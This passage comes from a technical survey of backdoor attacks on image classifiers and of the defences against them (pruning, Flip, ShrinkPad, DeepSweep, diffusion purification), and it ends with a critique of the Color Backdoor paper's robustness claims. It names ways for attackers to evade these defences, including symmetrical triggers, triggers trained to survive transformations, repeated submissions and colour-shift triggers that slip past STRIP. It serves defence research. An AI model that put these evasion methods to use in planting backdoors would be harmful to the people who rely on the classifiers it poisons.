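Reconstructive Neuron Pruning removes neurons, as Fine-Pruning does, but chooses them differently. The defender takes a few clean images and trains the model to misclassify them until it loses most of its clean accuracy. The backdoor largely survives because clean images barely activate it. The defender then freezes the damaged weights and learns a multiplier between 0 and 1 for each neuron to restore clean accuracy. Neurons that hinder this recovery end up with multipliers near 0, and the defender prunes them. A neuron that is active on clean images can therefore be pruned, which Fine-Pruning's ranking would rule out. An attack paper reports ASR and clean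 accuracy, and should also state how many clean images the defender had.

FT-SAM is a form of fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place because the model already does well on clean images and has little reason to change. FT-SAM looks for weights $w$ that do well on clean data even after the worst small disturbance $\delta$:

$$\min_w \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le r} L(w+\delta)$$

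Here $L$ is the error on the clean images and $r$ limits the size of the disturbance. This moves the weights further from the values the attacker gave them and tends to shrink the unusually large weights that many backdoors depend on.

SCALE-UP is closer to STRIP. The defender multiplies all the pixel values of an incoming image by 2, 3, 4 and so on, capping them at full brightness, and counts how often the label stays the same. Triggered images tend to keep their label longer than clean ones, so an image with a high share of unchanged labels is suspect. In Wu and colleagues' classification, SCALE-UP needs only access to the model, while STRIP also needs clean images. TeCo, a related method, applies several kinds of corruption at increasing strength and checks whether the label changes at a similar strength for each. SCALE-UP and TeCo are both detectors, so their results should be reported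 as true and false positive rates. Both can fail if the trigger does not survive the changes to the image, or if the attacker trains it to behave like the rest of the picture.

These methods have mostly been added to the older set rather than replacing it. *SoK* found that STRIP and Fine-Pruning were still the second and third most common baselines in its review of defence papers from 2018 to 2025, though a count over the whole period favours older methods. The 2024 architecture attack was tested against STRIP, and *SCRUB-FL* still built on the spectral score in June 2026. Keeping the older methods is useful because it makes new results comparable with earlier ones.

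The classical defences have well-known weaknesses. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that many of them work against a patch that the attacker reuses on every image but struggle when the trigger changes with the image. An attack with a changing trigger can therefore be expected to get past Neural Cleanse and STRIP, so a test against Reconstructive Neuron Pruning or FT-SAM would be more informative.

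## Flipping, shrinking and purifying images before classification

Most of the defences above need clean images, the training set or access to the model's inner workings. Someone who pays to use another company's classifier over the internet may have none of these, but can still alter each image before submitting it. The alteration has to stop the trigger from working while leaving the object recognisable.

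### Moving the trigger by a few pixels

In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, a short version of *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) measured how closely a trigger has to match the one in the training data. They trained two common classifier designs, VGG-19 and ResNet-34, on CIFAR-10, with a 3-by-3-pixel patch in the bottom right corner of a quarter of the training images. Moving the patch by two or three pixels at test time, in images 32 pixels wide, cut the ASR from 100% to below 50%. Darkening the patch's grey pixels also lowered the ASR, but brightening them did not.

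The training procedure may exaggerate this sensitivity. CIFAR-10 classifiers are usually trained on randomly cropped pictures, in which everything is shifted by a few pixels. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* cropped each picture before stamping the patch, so the network only saw the patch in one position. A victim who downloads poisoned pictures and then crops them at random would move the patch too, and the resulting backdoor might tolerate more movement.

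Li and colleagues used the weakness to build a pre-processing defence that transforms each picture before classification. They tested Flip, which mirrors the picture left to right, and ShrinkPad, which shrinks it by a few pixels and places it at a random position on a black background of the original size. ShrinkPad-4, for example, shrinks a 32 by 32 picture to 28 by 28. The table gives the VGG-19 results, with clean accuracy first and ASR second. For ShrinkPad-2 they reported only the ASR.

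| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | BadNets | Blended | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.9% / 100% | 91.5% / 100% | 91.3% / 95.6% |
| Flip | 91.0% / 1.1% | 91.1% / 0.9% | 90.5% / 95.7% |
| ShrinkPad-2 | ASR 22.7% | ASR 40.8% | ASR 67.1% |
| ShrinkPad-4 | 87.6% / 1.6% | 88.3% / 1.8% | 87.5% / 3.7% |

The label-consistent attack is a clean-label attack. The Blended trigger in these tests was a small square at 20% opacity, not a whole second image, so the results do not show how well the defence works against a trigger that covers the picture. Results were similar on ResNet-34, where the attack success rate (ASR) for BadNets was 0.8% after flipping, 14.9% after ShrinkPad-2 and 1.5% after ShrinkPad-4.

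Li and colleagues give no ASR for a clean model, but it can be roughly estimated from the clean accuracy. After flipping, the BadNets model mislabelled 9.0% of ordinary pictures. If these errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each class would receive 1.0% of the pictures, which is close to the measured ASR of 1.1%. The same calculation for ShrinkPad-4 gives 1.4%, against a measured 1.6%. In both cases the backdoor had almost stopped working.

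Flipping moves the BadNets patch from the bottom right corner to the bottom left, 29 pixels from its position in training. Clean accuracy hardly changes, because a mirrored bird still looks like a bird. The label-consistent attack survived flipping because its trigger was symmetrical, so the mirrored image had the same pattern in the same places. An attacker who expects flipping can therefore defeat it by choosing a symmetrical trigger. Flipping is also unsuitable where direction matters, since a mirrored "turn right" sign means "turn left".

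ShrinkPad doesn't have that weakness, but its random placement sometimes puts the trigger back where it started. ShrinkPad-2 shrinks the picture to 30 by 30, which fits on the background in nine positions. One of these returns the patch to its original corner, and three more leave it no more than a pixel away in either direction, so an ASR of 22.7% is plausible. ShrinkPad-4 has 25 positions, and only one returns the patch to its original corner.

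Random placement also helps an attacker who can submit the same picture repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 22.7% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 92% of the time.

Changing an image's colours was much less effective than moving the image. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* varied hue, contrast, brightness and saturation at four strengths each, and the ASR of BadNets on ResNet-34 stayed at 100% every time. Adding random noise also failed, as it had against the Blended backdoor. The paper concludes that defenders should prefer transformations that move pixels. That advice suits patch triggers, but moving pixels cannot displace a trigger that has no position, such as the colour shift in the Color Backdoor attack.

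The transformations that need little computation did better than two of the classical defences in one test. The trigger was a universal adversarial perturbation, a faint pattern computed from a clean model to change that model's classification of most images.

| VGG-19, perturbation as trigger | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.9% | 100% |
| Neural Cleanse | 48.0% | 100% |
| Fine-Pruning | 46.9% | 0% |
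| Flip | 88.9% | 3.6% |
| ShrinkPad-4 | 85.0% | 12.4% |

Fine-Pruning worked much better on ResNet-34, where it left a clean accuracy of 87.8% and an attack success rate of 1.6%, so its poor result on VGG-19 may depend on the network. Neural Cleanse failed on both networks. It also took about 30,000 seconds (more than eight hours) to prepare for VGG-19, while Flip and ShrinkPad needed no preparation.

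### Training the trigger to survive

An attacker can prepare for a transformation by including it in training. Li and colleagues applied a random flip and a random ShrinkPad of up to four pixels to the poisoned images, drawing a new combination each time, so the network learned to react to the patch in many positions and at slightly different sizes.

BadNets trained this way reached an ASR of 100% on both networks, both with no defence and against flipping, ShrinkPad-2 and ShrinkPad-4. The strengthened Blended attack scored between 98.7% and 100%. The label-consistent attack did less well on VGG-19, with 90.9% after ShrinkPad-4 and 86.0% with no defence, compared with 95.6% for the ordinary version. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the network having to learn a more varied trigger from a small number of poisoned pictures.

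If only the poisoned training pictures had black borders, the network might learn to treat the border as the trigger, and the border ShrinkPad adds would then activate the backdoor on its own. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* rules this out by applying the same random transformations to the clean training pictures. For the strengthened attacks, it reports only the ASR, so their effect on clean accuracy is unknown.

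The protection covers only the range the attacker trained for. The ASR dropped sharply once ShrinkPad removed more than the four pixels used in training. The attack weakened in the same way when the attacker trained for a range of less than four pixels and the defender used ShrinkPad-4. Each side therefore benefits from choosing a larger range than the other, but clean accuracy falls further as the defender shrinks images more.

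The attack also depends on the poisoned pictures reaching the network intact. Li, Chen and Chen (2026) found in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* that ordinary compression of the training data can stop many invisible triggers from planting a backdoor.

Photographing a trigger changes its position and size much as ShrinkPad does, so Li and colleagues expected the strengthened attack to work on photographs. They printed some triggered CIFAR-10 pictures and photographed them from near and far. The strengthened model classified every photograph as a deer, the target class, while the ordinary BadNets model classified none of them as a deer. Li and colleagues give no success rate and show only a handful of photographs. Even five successes out of five would be compatible with a true success rate of just under 50%. Researchers have since run much larger camera tests.

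### DeepSweep: choosing among 71 transformations

A defender could combine Flip and ShrinkPad with many other operations. In *DeepSweep*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) collected 71 operations and searched for the combination that best suppressed a set of known attacks. Of the 71 operations, 22 mainly move or drop pixels, 16 compress the picture or reduce the number of brightness levels, and 27 add noise or change colours. The other six are more elaborate operations that other researchers had designed against adversarial examples, which are pictures altered to fool a model that has no backdoor.

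They tested against eight attacks on object, traffic-sign and face classifiers. They used three to guide the search: a watermark across the whole face, an invisible perturbation, and a small pattern in the corner. They held back the other five to check whether the chosen combination also worked on attacks not used in the search.

The procedure also changes the model, so it needs more than ShrinkPad does:

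1. Apply each function to 200 clean pictures and 200 triggered pictures for each of the three search attacks.
2. Discard any function that reduces clean accuracy to 70% or less on any of the three models, and keep the six with the lowest average ASR.
3. Apply all six to 10,000 clean pictures and fine-tune the suspect model on the results for five passes.
4. Try every combination of the six on the triggered pictures and keep the one with the lowest ASR for use on incoming images.

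The fine-tuning weakens the backdoor, as in Fine-Pruning. It also trains the network to classify distorted images, so the defender can distort incoming images more heavily without losing as much clean accuracy.

These are the six functions that passed the second step, before any fine-tuning:

| Function | Average ASR | Lowest clean accuracy on the three models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 89.5% |
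| Shift, rotate and rescale at random | 58.3% | 74.0% |
| Lighten, then smooth with a median filter | 59.5% | 79.0% |
| Shrink to 80%, smooth, enlarge | 67.1% | 84.5% |
| Shrink to between 80% and 100%, pad at random | 73.8% | 84.5% |
| Increase contrast, shrink to 75%, smooth, enlarge | 78.3% | 70.5% |
| Bend the picture like a distorting lens | 89.2% | 71.5% |

A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, which removes isolated bright or dark dots. With 200 pictures per attack, the small gap between the first two functions could easily be due to chance. More importantly, no function that kept clean accuracy above 70% reduced the average attack success rate below 58.3%.

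These figures are far worse than Li and colleagues' results for ShrinkPad-4, even though the fourth function is nearly the same operation. The results differ mostly because the triggers were different. The fourth function left the ASR at 94.0% for the watermark, which covers the whole picture and still covers most of it after a small shift. But it also left the ASR at 62.5% for the small corner pattern, so shrinking can fail against a patch too.

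The fourth step selected the first three functions in the table. Qiu and colleagues report that combining these with fine-tuning reduced the ASR of the three search attacks to very small values, with an acceptable loss of accuracy. Using all six functions on incoming images without fine-tuning worked satisfactorily against only the corner pattern. Qiu and colleagues also report that the full method reduced the ASR of all eight attacks and outperformed Neural Cleanse, Fine-Pruning with and without fine-tuning, ShrinkPad-4, and a flipping defence.

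The five held-back attacks are a useful check, but they are not entirely new. One is the same kind of watermark on a different data set, and another two use a coloured square in the corner. The procedure also lets the defender repeat the search with any attack that the first result failed to stop, after which that attack would no longer be an independent test. Qiu and colleagues leave out triggers that belong naturally in the scene, such as a pair of glasses or a green car, because image transformations are not meant to remove them.

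The comparison with ShrinkPad is also uneven, because this method needs clean pictures and access to the model's weights, and ShrinkPad needs neither. Ten thousand pictures is a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training set. The face data set has only 11,070 training pictures, so a defender with 10,000 clean ones could nearly replace it and train her own classifier.

### When noise and blur do more harm to the classifier

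Attack papers often run the same kind of experiment to show that their triggers survive. *Poison Ink* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) hides a trigger in the outlines of the objects in each picture. The outlines move with the objects, so shifting or rotating the picture should not separate the trigger from the outlines.

Zhang and colleagues trained all the attacks in their main comparison with Li and colleagues' strengthening method. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) was 99.98% after flipping, so the strengthening evidently worked for that transformation, but only 22.0% after shrinking and padding. Li and colleagues had reported 100% for both. Zhang and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data instead of 25%, and may have used a different range of transformations in training. Either difference could explain the gap, but the result shows that the method does not guarantee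 an ASR near 100%.

Poison Ink also depended on the strengthening. Its ASR after shrinking and padding was 83.1% with the strengthening and 39.8% without it, although Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot control how the victim trains. They summarise its robustness on CIFAR-10 as an average ASR of 93.5%, but that average includes the test with no transformation, and a defender would choose the most effective transformation.

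A separate test used harsher operations. Mixup blends the picture with a clean one, Cutout blanks out part of it, and CutMix replaces part of it with a piece of a clean picture. The results again give clean accuracy first, then ASR.

| Operation on the input | ImageNet subset, 100 classes | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% / 98.5% | 92.9% / 99.9% |
| Random noise | 56.3% / 88.4% | 55.2% / 89.5% |
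| Blur | 73.8% / 90.4% | 52.5% / 40.6% |
| Mixup | 22.8% / 73.6% | 45.8% / 85.7% |
| Cutout | 56.4% / 90.4% | 65.8% / 72.4% |
| CutMix | 47.2% / 90.6% | 61.8% / 85.1% |

The trigger survives these operations, which Zhang and colleagues present as evidence that the attack is robust. But most of the operations would be useless as defences against any attack. On the defence effectiveness rate that Wu and colleagues use, seven of the ten results fall below 0.5, the score for doing nothing. Applying Mixup to the ImageNet pictures would reduce clean accuracy by 58 points and still leave an ASR of 73.6%.

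Blur on CIFAR-10 has the best score, 0.59. It lowered the ASR by 59 points, but the classifier then mislabelled almost half of all ordinary pictures. The same blur did much less damage on ImageNet because its 3-by-3-pixel averaging window spans just over 1% of the width of a 224-pixel ImageNet picture, compared with about 9% for a CIFAR-10 picture. The ImageNet result is the most informative one in the table, since a defender might accept a 6.7-point loss of accuracy, yet the attack still succeeded 90.4% of the time.

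Zhang and colleagues also tried RCA-SOC, a filter designed against adversarial examples. It emphasises the important parts of a picture and strengthens outlines, which makes it a poor choice against a trigger hidden in outlines. It reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.9% to 11.5%, barely above random guessing among ten classes, but the ASR was still 77.8%.

### Repairing the picture with a generative model

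Blur strong enough to remove a trigger also removes detail that the classifier needs. Purification methods also damage the picture, but then repair it with a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images. If the model has learned what ordinary photographs look like, it may restore a bird's feathers without restoring the trigger.

Zero-shot image purification (ZIP), published in 2023, uses a diffusion model, which produces pictures by removing noise in many small steps. According to *BDFirewall* (2025), a paper on a later defence, ZIP turns the picture grey and blurs it by averaging neighbouring pixels, then uses the diffusion model to restore the damaged content. SampDetox, from 2024, adds noise to the picture and uses a diffusion model to remove it, with a step in between to locate the trigger. Neither method needs access to the classifier's weights.

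In *Lite-BD*, Miah and Bi (2026) tested both methods against ten attacks as baselines for their own defence, which needs less computation. Lite-BD first shrinks the picture by a random amount and enlarges it with a super-resolution network, a model that adds plausible detail to small pictures. If the classifier's label changes, the defence uses the new label. If it doesn't, the defence removes one band of spatial frequencies at a time, from broad gradients to fine texture, and runs the classifier again each time. A picture whose label never changes counts as clean and keeps its original label.

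They chose shrinking and enlarging after comparing ten operations on 100 pictures and five attacks, where it lowered the ASR most on average. Their main results on CIFAR-10 include these:

| CIFAR-10 | ZIP | SampDetox | Lite-BD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, BadNets with a 6 by 6 patch | 100% | 98.8% | 2.4% |
| ASR, label-consistent | 100% | 93.8% | 0.0% |
| ASR, Blended | 6.4% | 6.3% | 2.3% |
| ASR, WaNet | 5.4% | 5.4% | 5.2% |
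| ASR, Poison Ink | 5.7% | 4.6% | 14.8% |
| Average ASR, ten attacks | 40.4% | 29.4% | 7.2% |
| Average clean accuracy (93.3% undefended) | 87.9% | 77.9% | 88.2% |
| Seconds per picture | 1.70 | 6.17 | 0.05 |

The repair step helps with subtle triggers. Blur alone lowered the accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' classifier by 40 points and left the ASR of Poison Ink at 40.6%. ZIP, which also starts by blurring, reduced that ASR to 5.7% and kept clean accuracy at 88.0%. ZIP's average ASR of 40.4% is misleading because it combines six attacks that ZIP reduced to about 10% or less with four that stayed at 75% or more.

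The oldest and simplest trigger defeated both diffusion methods. Miah and Bi suggest that a patch of 6 by 6 pixels is large enough for the diffusion model to reconstruct. The model works from what remains of the damaged image, where the blurred patch is still a distinct block, so it may restore the patch along with the bird. A smaller patch might not survive, but they tested only one size. *Mask and Restore* (2023), which describes a defence that hides parts of the picture and fills them in, cautions that changing the trigger's size may change how such methods compare.

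The ASR alone can again be misleading. Miah and Bi also ran ShrinkPad, which cut the ASR of SIG, an attack that adds faint waves to the picture, to 0.1%. But the classifier labelled only 36.1% of those pictures correctly and gave most of them a wrong label other than the one the attacker wanted.

These figures call for caution because Miah and Bi ran the competing methods themselves, and their ShrinkPad results look unusually bad. Average clean accuracy fell to 69.6% on CIFAR-10 and 8.2% on traffic signs, while Li and colleagues measured between 87.5% and 91.4% on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues found similarly small losses with nearly the same operation. Miah and Bi probably used much harsher settings, and poor settings may also have hurt the diffusion methods.

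One Lite-BD result is also hard to explain. For the LIRA attack on traffic signs, the table lists 80.4% of triggered pictures as receiving their correct label and 51.5% as receiving the target class. If both figures describe the same pictures, almost a third of them must already have belonged to the target class, which is far too many for a data set with 43 classes.

Lite-BD's advantage is smaller on traffic signs. Its average ASR there was 20.0%, compared with 24.2% for SampDetox, and it restored the correct label less often (68.0% versus 78.3%). Against BadNets, it left an ASR of 54.4%, more than twice SampDetox's 24.2%. Miah and Bi point out that the diffusion models had an advantage because they were trained on the data sets used for the tests, while Lite-BD used networks trained on other pictures.

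Other researchers have also seen ZIP fail against patches, which makes that part of the rerun more credible. *BadToken* (2025) used ZIP to purify triggered images for a backdoored image-captioning model. The purified images looked natural, but the diffusion model had often restored the trigger too, particularly when it was a patch. In one example, the captioning model still described two dogs as two cats. The test was qualitative, with no ASR reported after purification, and captioning is a different task from classification.

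Running time is a further obstacle. At the speeds Miah and Bi report, processing the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 4.7 hours with ZIP and 17 hours with SampDetox, but only eight minutes with Lite-BD. ZIP took 1.74 seconds per traffic sign, during which a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would cover about 24 metres. SampDetox took 5.91 seconds, during which the car would cover about 82 metres.

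A much larger run gives a similar estimate for ZIP. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025), a study of attacks on systems that look up pictures to help answer questions, purified 335,135 images in about 23 hours on four A100 graphics cards, or roughly one second per image on each card. Purification also lowered accuracy with no attack from 82% to 70%.

Slow methods are also tested on fewer images. *Mask and Restore* compared its defence with DiffPure, an earlier diffusion method designed against adversarial examples, on only 500 images because each one took so long. DiffPure removed only some of the triggers and lowered clean accuracy. The paper attributes the lower accuracy to the diffusion model altering image content, a particular problem for face recognition because small details distinguish one person from another.

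Newer methods try to adjust the damage they do to an image to suit the trigger. The paper on *BDFirewall* attributes ZIP's failures to treating every picture in the same way, and its own defence handles the most visible triggers first and the least visible last. *SemPurify* (2026) describes a method that guides the repair with information about what the picture shows, including tags that name its contents. A text-to-image model then restores the image to match those tags. The experimenters tested the method on classifiers, encoders that match pictures with text, and generative models, and report that it reliably removes backdoors while preserving the picture's meaning.

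Preserving an image's meaning should help with the altered faces and lost detail that earlier methods produced, but it could be a disadvantage if the trigger is an ordinary object. For example, if the trigger is a pair of sunglasses, a repair method that tags them as part of the scene would presumably keep them.

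## The Color Backdoor paper: a complete robustness test worked through

Most of the triggers described so far sit in one spot or depend on fine detail, so moving or smoothing the picture can break them. *Color Backdoor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a trigger that adds the same colour shift to every pixel. Because the shift doesn't depend on position or fine detail, it should survive most of the operations in the previous section. The paper tests it against three kinds of pre-processing, five older defences and two defences designed to counter it, and reports a camera test in the appendix.

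### The models and the rival attacks

A pixel has three colour values, which can be written together as $p_i$. With $t$ for the shift, the triggered pixel is

$$p_i' = p_i + t$$

and $t$ is the same for every pixel of every picture. The attacker supplies dirty-label data and has no control over training. Jiang and colleagues chose $t$ with a search that favoured shifts a small stand-in network learned easily, within limits on how much the pictures could change.

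They tested four data sets: CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100 with 100 classes, the German traffic signs (GTSRB), and ImageNet, which has much larger photographs. The poisoning rate was 5%, and the target was the first class in each set. These are the results with no defence:

| Data set | Clean accuracy, clean model | Clean accuracy, poisoned model | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.05% | 89.77% | 97.55% |
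| CIFAR-100 | 66.86% | 65.86% | 96.27% |
| GTSRB | 93.33% | 93.36% | 99.70% |
| ImageNet | 71.67% | 69.11% | 98.16% |

These results don't include an ASR for the clean models, and a strong tint can confuse even a classifier that has no backdoor. *Rethinking the Design of Backdoor Triggers and Adversarial Perturbations* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a longer journal version of the work, reports that randomly chosen colour shifts fooled a clean CIFAR-10 model 59.07% of the time. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each class would receive about 6.6% of the pictures, though a single fixed tint might push most of them into one or two classes. The backdoor is surely real when the ASR is 97.55%, but the missing baseline matters more for the lower figures further on.

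The tint is also fairly strong. The search requires a peak signal-to-noise ratio of at least 20 decibels, which allows a typical change of up to a tenth of the brightness range, or about 25 levels out of 255. In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues raised this minimum to 24 decibels (about 16 levels) and tightened the other limits too, and the ImageNet ASR fell to 90.66%. They did not repeat the pre-processing tests with the fainter tint, so some of the robustness may come from the trigger's strength rather than from its being a colour shift.

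The eight rival attacks include BadNets, Blended and WaNet. Of the other five, Input-aware generates a different trigger for each picture, Refool adds a reflection like one in a window, and Filter applies an effect from a photo app. L0-norm and L2-norm add small perturbations, with L0-norm limiting how many pixels change and L2-norm limiting the overall size of the change.

Jiang and colleagues left out attacks that need control of training, but they kept WaNet, whose inventors controlled training. They trained WaNet and Input-aware with those attacks' default settings, on different networks from the other attacks. WaNet's default poisoning rate is about 10%, so its results may be based on twice as much poisoned data as the other attacks' results.

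### DeepSweep, ShrinkPad and JPEG

The three pre-processing defences were a version of DeepSweep, ShrinkPad set to shrink images by two pixels, and JPEG compression at a moderate quality setting of 75. The table gives the ASR, in per cent, of six of the nine attacks on CIFAR-10. The last column is recalculated from the paper's figures.

| Attack | No defence | DeepSweep | ShrinkPad-2 | JPEG | Reported average ASR | Mean ASR, three defences |
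|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color Backdoor | 97.55 | 87.64 | 93.61 | 96.89 | 93.92 | 92.71 |
| Refool | 92.47 | 86.37 | 93.51 | 44.57 | 79.23 | 74.82 |
| Filter | 99.14 | 85.56 | 92.57 | 23.16 | 75.11 | 67.10 |
| BadNets | 99.98 | 54.64 | 75.20 | 41.56 | 67.85 | 57.13 |
| WaNet | 96.14 | 45.66 | 57.13 | 13.05 | 53.00 | 38.61 |
| L2-norm | 99.86 | 15.73 | 12.21 | 9.23 | 34.26 | 12.39 |

The reported average of 93.92% for Color Backdoor includes the result with no defence:

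$$\frac{97.55 + 87.64 + 93.61 + 96.89}{4} = 93.92$$

The mean over the three defences alone is 92.71%. Including the undefended result in the average makes every attack look more robust than it was, especially the weakest ones. Without it, L2-norm's mean drops from 34.26% to 12.39%, and Color Backdoor's lead over Refool, the runner-up, grows from 14.7 to 17.9 points.

That lead comes almost entirely from JPEG, which reduced Refool to 44.57% and Filter to 23.16% but took only 0.66 points off Color Backdoor. JPEG stores each block of 8 by 8 pixels as an average plus finer variation, and saves most of its space by discarding the finer part. A uniform tint mainly changes the averages, which is probably why JPEG had so little effect on it. Under ShrinkPad, Color Backdoor beat Refool by 0.1 points and Filter by 1.0. Under DeepSweep, it beat them by 1.3 and 2.1 points. The paper gives no spread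 over repeated training runs, so gaps this small could be due to chance.

The lowest ASR in each row is more useful to a defender than either average. It is 87.64% for Color Backdoor and at most 44.57% for each of the other attacks.

The operations also lowered the Color Backdoor model's clean accuracy, by 4.3 points for DeepSweep, 3.6 for ShrinkPad and 8.0 for JPEG. JPEG lowered it by between 6 and 8 points for the models of the five rival attacks in the table. JPEG's defence effectiveness rate against Color Backdoor is 0.46, where 0.5 is equivalent to doing nothing, so the model's owner would be better off without it. On CIFAR-100, JPEG reduced clean accuracy by 12.3 points. Training the classifier on compressed pictures might recover some of the lost accuracy.

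These tests used a smaller version of DeepSweep than the original. Qiu and colleagues used six transformations for fine-tuning and three on input images, while Jiang and colleagues mention two in all. This may be why BadNets kept an ASR of 54.64%.

*Appendix for Color Backdoor* (2023) repeats the three tests on CIFAR-100 and the traffic signs. On the signs, BadNets, the oldest attack in the table, had an ASR of 99.99% after ShrinkPad and 93.38% after JPEG, compared with 99.29% and 99.13% for Color Backdoor. The paper says such triggers are generally vulnerable to most pre-processing. This holds for BadNets on CIFAR-10, but on traffic signs only DeepSweep lowered its ASR substantially.

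The pre-processing tests used only 32 by 32 pixel images, with none from ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues found that the same blur did much less damage to a trigger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. JPEG compression may likewise do less damage to Refool and Filter on large photographs, which would shrink Color Backdoor's lead.

Jiang and colleagues attribute their advantage over Filter to a search that estimates each trigger's "effectiveness (and robustness)". But the search scores a trigger only on how easily the stand-in network learned it, with a penalty for visible change. It never tests whether the trigger still works after a picture is compressed or shrunk. Randomly chosen colour shifts reached an ASR of 92.02% on CIFAR-10 with no defence. Running one of them through JPEG would have shown whether the search affected robustness.

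### Why BadNets did so much better here

In the experiments that introduced ShrinkPad, Li and colleagues found that ShrinkPad-2 cut the ASR of BadNets to 22.7% on one network and 14.9% on another. Here it was 75.20%, with the same data set, the same attack and the same shrinkage. The setups differ in several ways, which the fuller account in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* makes it possible to list:

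| | *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* | *Color Backdoor* |
|---|---|---|
| Network | VGG-19 and ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 |
| Poisoning rate | 25% | 5% |
| Patch | 3 by 3 pixels, bottom right | Size and position not given |
| Random cropping in training | Before adding the patch | Not given |
| Place of the shrunken picture | Random | Not given |
| Target class | Deer | Aeroplanes |
| Clean accuracy, no defence | 91.9% and 94.1% | 89.20% |
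| ASR of BadNets after ShrinkPad-2 | 22.7% and 14.9% | 75.20% |

The poisoning rate is an unlikely cause, since less poison normally weakens an attack. The target class probably matters little, because the patch worked almost every time without a defence.

Cropping is a better candidate, because a backdoor may tolerate more movement if the victim crops pictures that already contain the patch. The attacker in *Color Backdoor* releases a finished data set, so any random cropping by the victim would happen after the patch was added.

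A bigger patch could have the same effect, because more of it would still overlap its old position after the move. The padding may also matter. Li and colleagues placed the shrunken picture at random, which can push the patch up to two pixels from its corner in each direction. If Jiang and colleagues always centred the picture, the patch would be at most about one pixel out of place. The high ASR of BadNets under ShrinkPad on CIFAR-100 (78.78%) and on traffic signs (99.99%) suggests that something in the common setup is responsible, but not which part.

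Someone could probably resolve the discrepancy between 15% and 75% by training BadNets twice, once with cropping before the patch is added and once with cropping after, and then testing each model with both kinds of padding. Until then, neither figure can be taken as the result for BadNets under ShrinkPad-2.

An ASR of 22.7% for BadNets would have made Color Backdoor's lead much larger, so the discrepancy does not favour Color Backdoor. But it does show how much the results reported for a competing attack can depend on details that papers leave out. *Color Backdoor* also used a weak setting for ShrinkPad. It reports results only for shrinking images by two pixels, while Li and colleagues got the ASR of BadNets below 2% by shrinking them by four.

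### The five older defences

**Neural Cleanse.** The poisoned model passed, with an anomaly score close to the clean model's and below the threshold of 2. This is expected, because Neural Cleanse measures a trigger's size by adding up its mask values. To imitate a tint, its search would need a mask value of perhaps 0.2 on each of the 1,024 pixels, or about 205 in total. That is slightly more than a solid square of 14 by 14 pixels, which is about the size at which the method stopped working on traffic signs. The result is still informative, because Neural Cleanse did catch WaNet, another trigger that changes the whole picture, until WaNet's inventors altered the training.

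The test shows that a search for small patches does not flag this model. A defender who suspected a tint could search for that instead, finding three numbers for each label rather than the 4,096 in a mask and pattern. Jiang and colleagues did not try this, and it seems the most obvious way to adapt Neural Cleanse to their attack.

**Grad-CAM.** The heatmap for a picture with the colour trigger looked like the heatmap for the original, with both centred on the object, while a BadNets patch showed up clearly. Another figure in the paper uses LIME, a tool that hides parts of a picture and records how the model's answer changes. LIME attributed the answer to the object in the clean picture, but to the whole picture in the triggered one. Two figures are too few to show how often LIME would detect the trigger, but a normal Grad-CAM heatmap clearly doesn't rule out a visible sign of it.

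**Fine-Pruning.** Jiang and colleagues removed neurons from the last convolutional layer until clean accuracy had dropped by more than 8%, twice the drop that Liu and colleagues allowed. They report that the ASR was always higher than clean accuracy, "making backdoor mitigation impossible". But a defence can be useful even if the ASR stays above clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy started at 65.86%, so pruning could have cut the ASR from 96% to 70% and still left it higher than clean accuracy. They don't state in the text what the ASR was when pruning stopped.

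They also describe only the pruning, not the fine-tuning that follows it. The DeepSweep test partly fills this gap because it included five passes of fine-tuning, after which the ASR was still 87.64%.

STRIP mixes the submitted picture with clean ones and flags it if the label hardly changes. Jiang and colleagues compare the prediction entropies for "a clean sample and a triggered sample" and find the distributions very similar. If that means one picture of each kind, it's very little evidence.

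Their explanation for the result is plausible. Let $x$ be the original picture and $z$ the clean picture mixed into it. With equal weights, the mixture is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x + t) + \tfrac{1}{2}z = \tfrac{1}{2}(x + z) + \tfrac{1}{2}t$$

Only half of the tint remains, mixed with another picture's colours. A beach or forest picture changes the overall colour much more than the remaining tint does, so the network can no longer detect the trigger and its predictions vary, as they do for a clean picture. A bright patch also loses half its strength, but it keeps its shape and stands out from its surroundings.

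So the trigger passes STRIP because it is fragile to mixing. It can still be robust to other operations, as the paper mainly claims. Mixing isn't a simple remedy for the defender, because it also ruins ordinary pictures, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' Mixup test.

A pre-processing defence fails if the trigger survives the operation, but a detector like STRIP looks for labels that stay the same when an operation should change them. An attack that withstood every operation would therefore be easy to detect. Color Backdoor avoids STRIP because STRIP's operation breaks its trigger, so detectors that use other operations would be a harder test.

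Results in the journal version give some idea of how well such a detector would work. Jiang and colleagues reduced CIFAR-10 pictures from eight bits per colour to two, leaving four levels each of red, green and blue. Clean accuracy dropped from 89.77% to 38.64%, while the ASR fell only from 97.55% to 95.30%. At least 92.8% of triggered pictures must therefore have been assigned to the target class both before and after the reduction. Between 28% and 49% of clean pictures would have kept their original predicted label. Flagging every picture whose label stayed the same would raise far too many false alarms, but the difference is large enough that SCALE-UP or TeCo, which combine several such changes, might well do better than STRIP.

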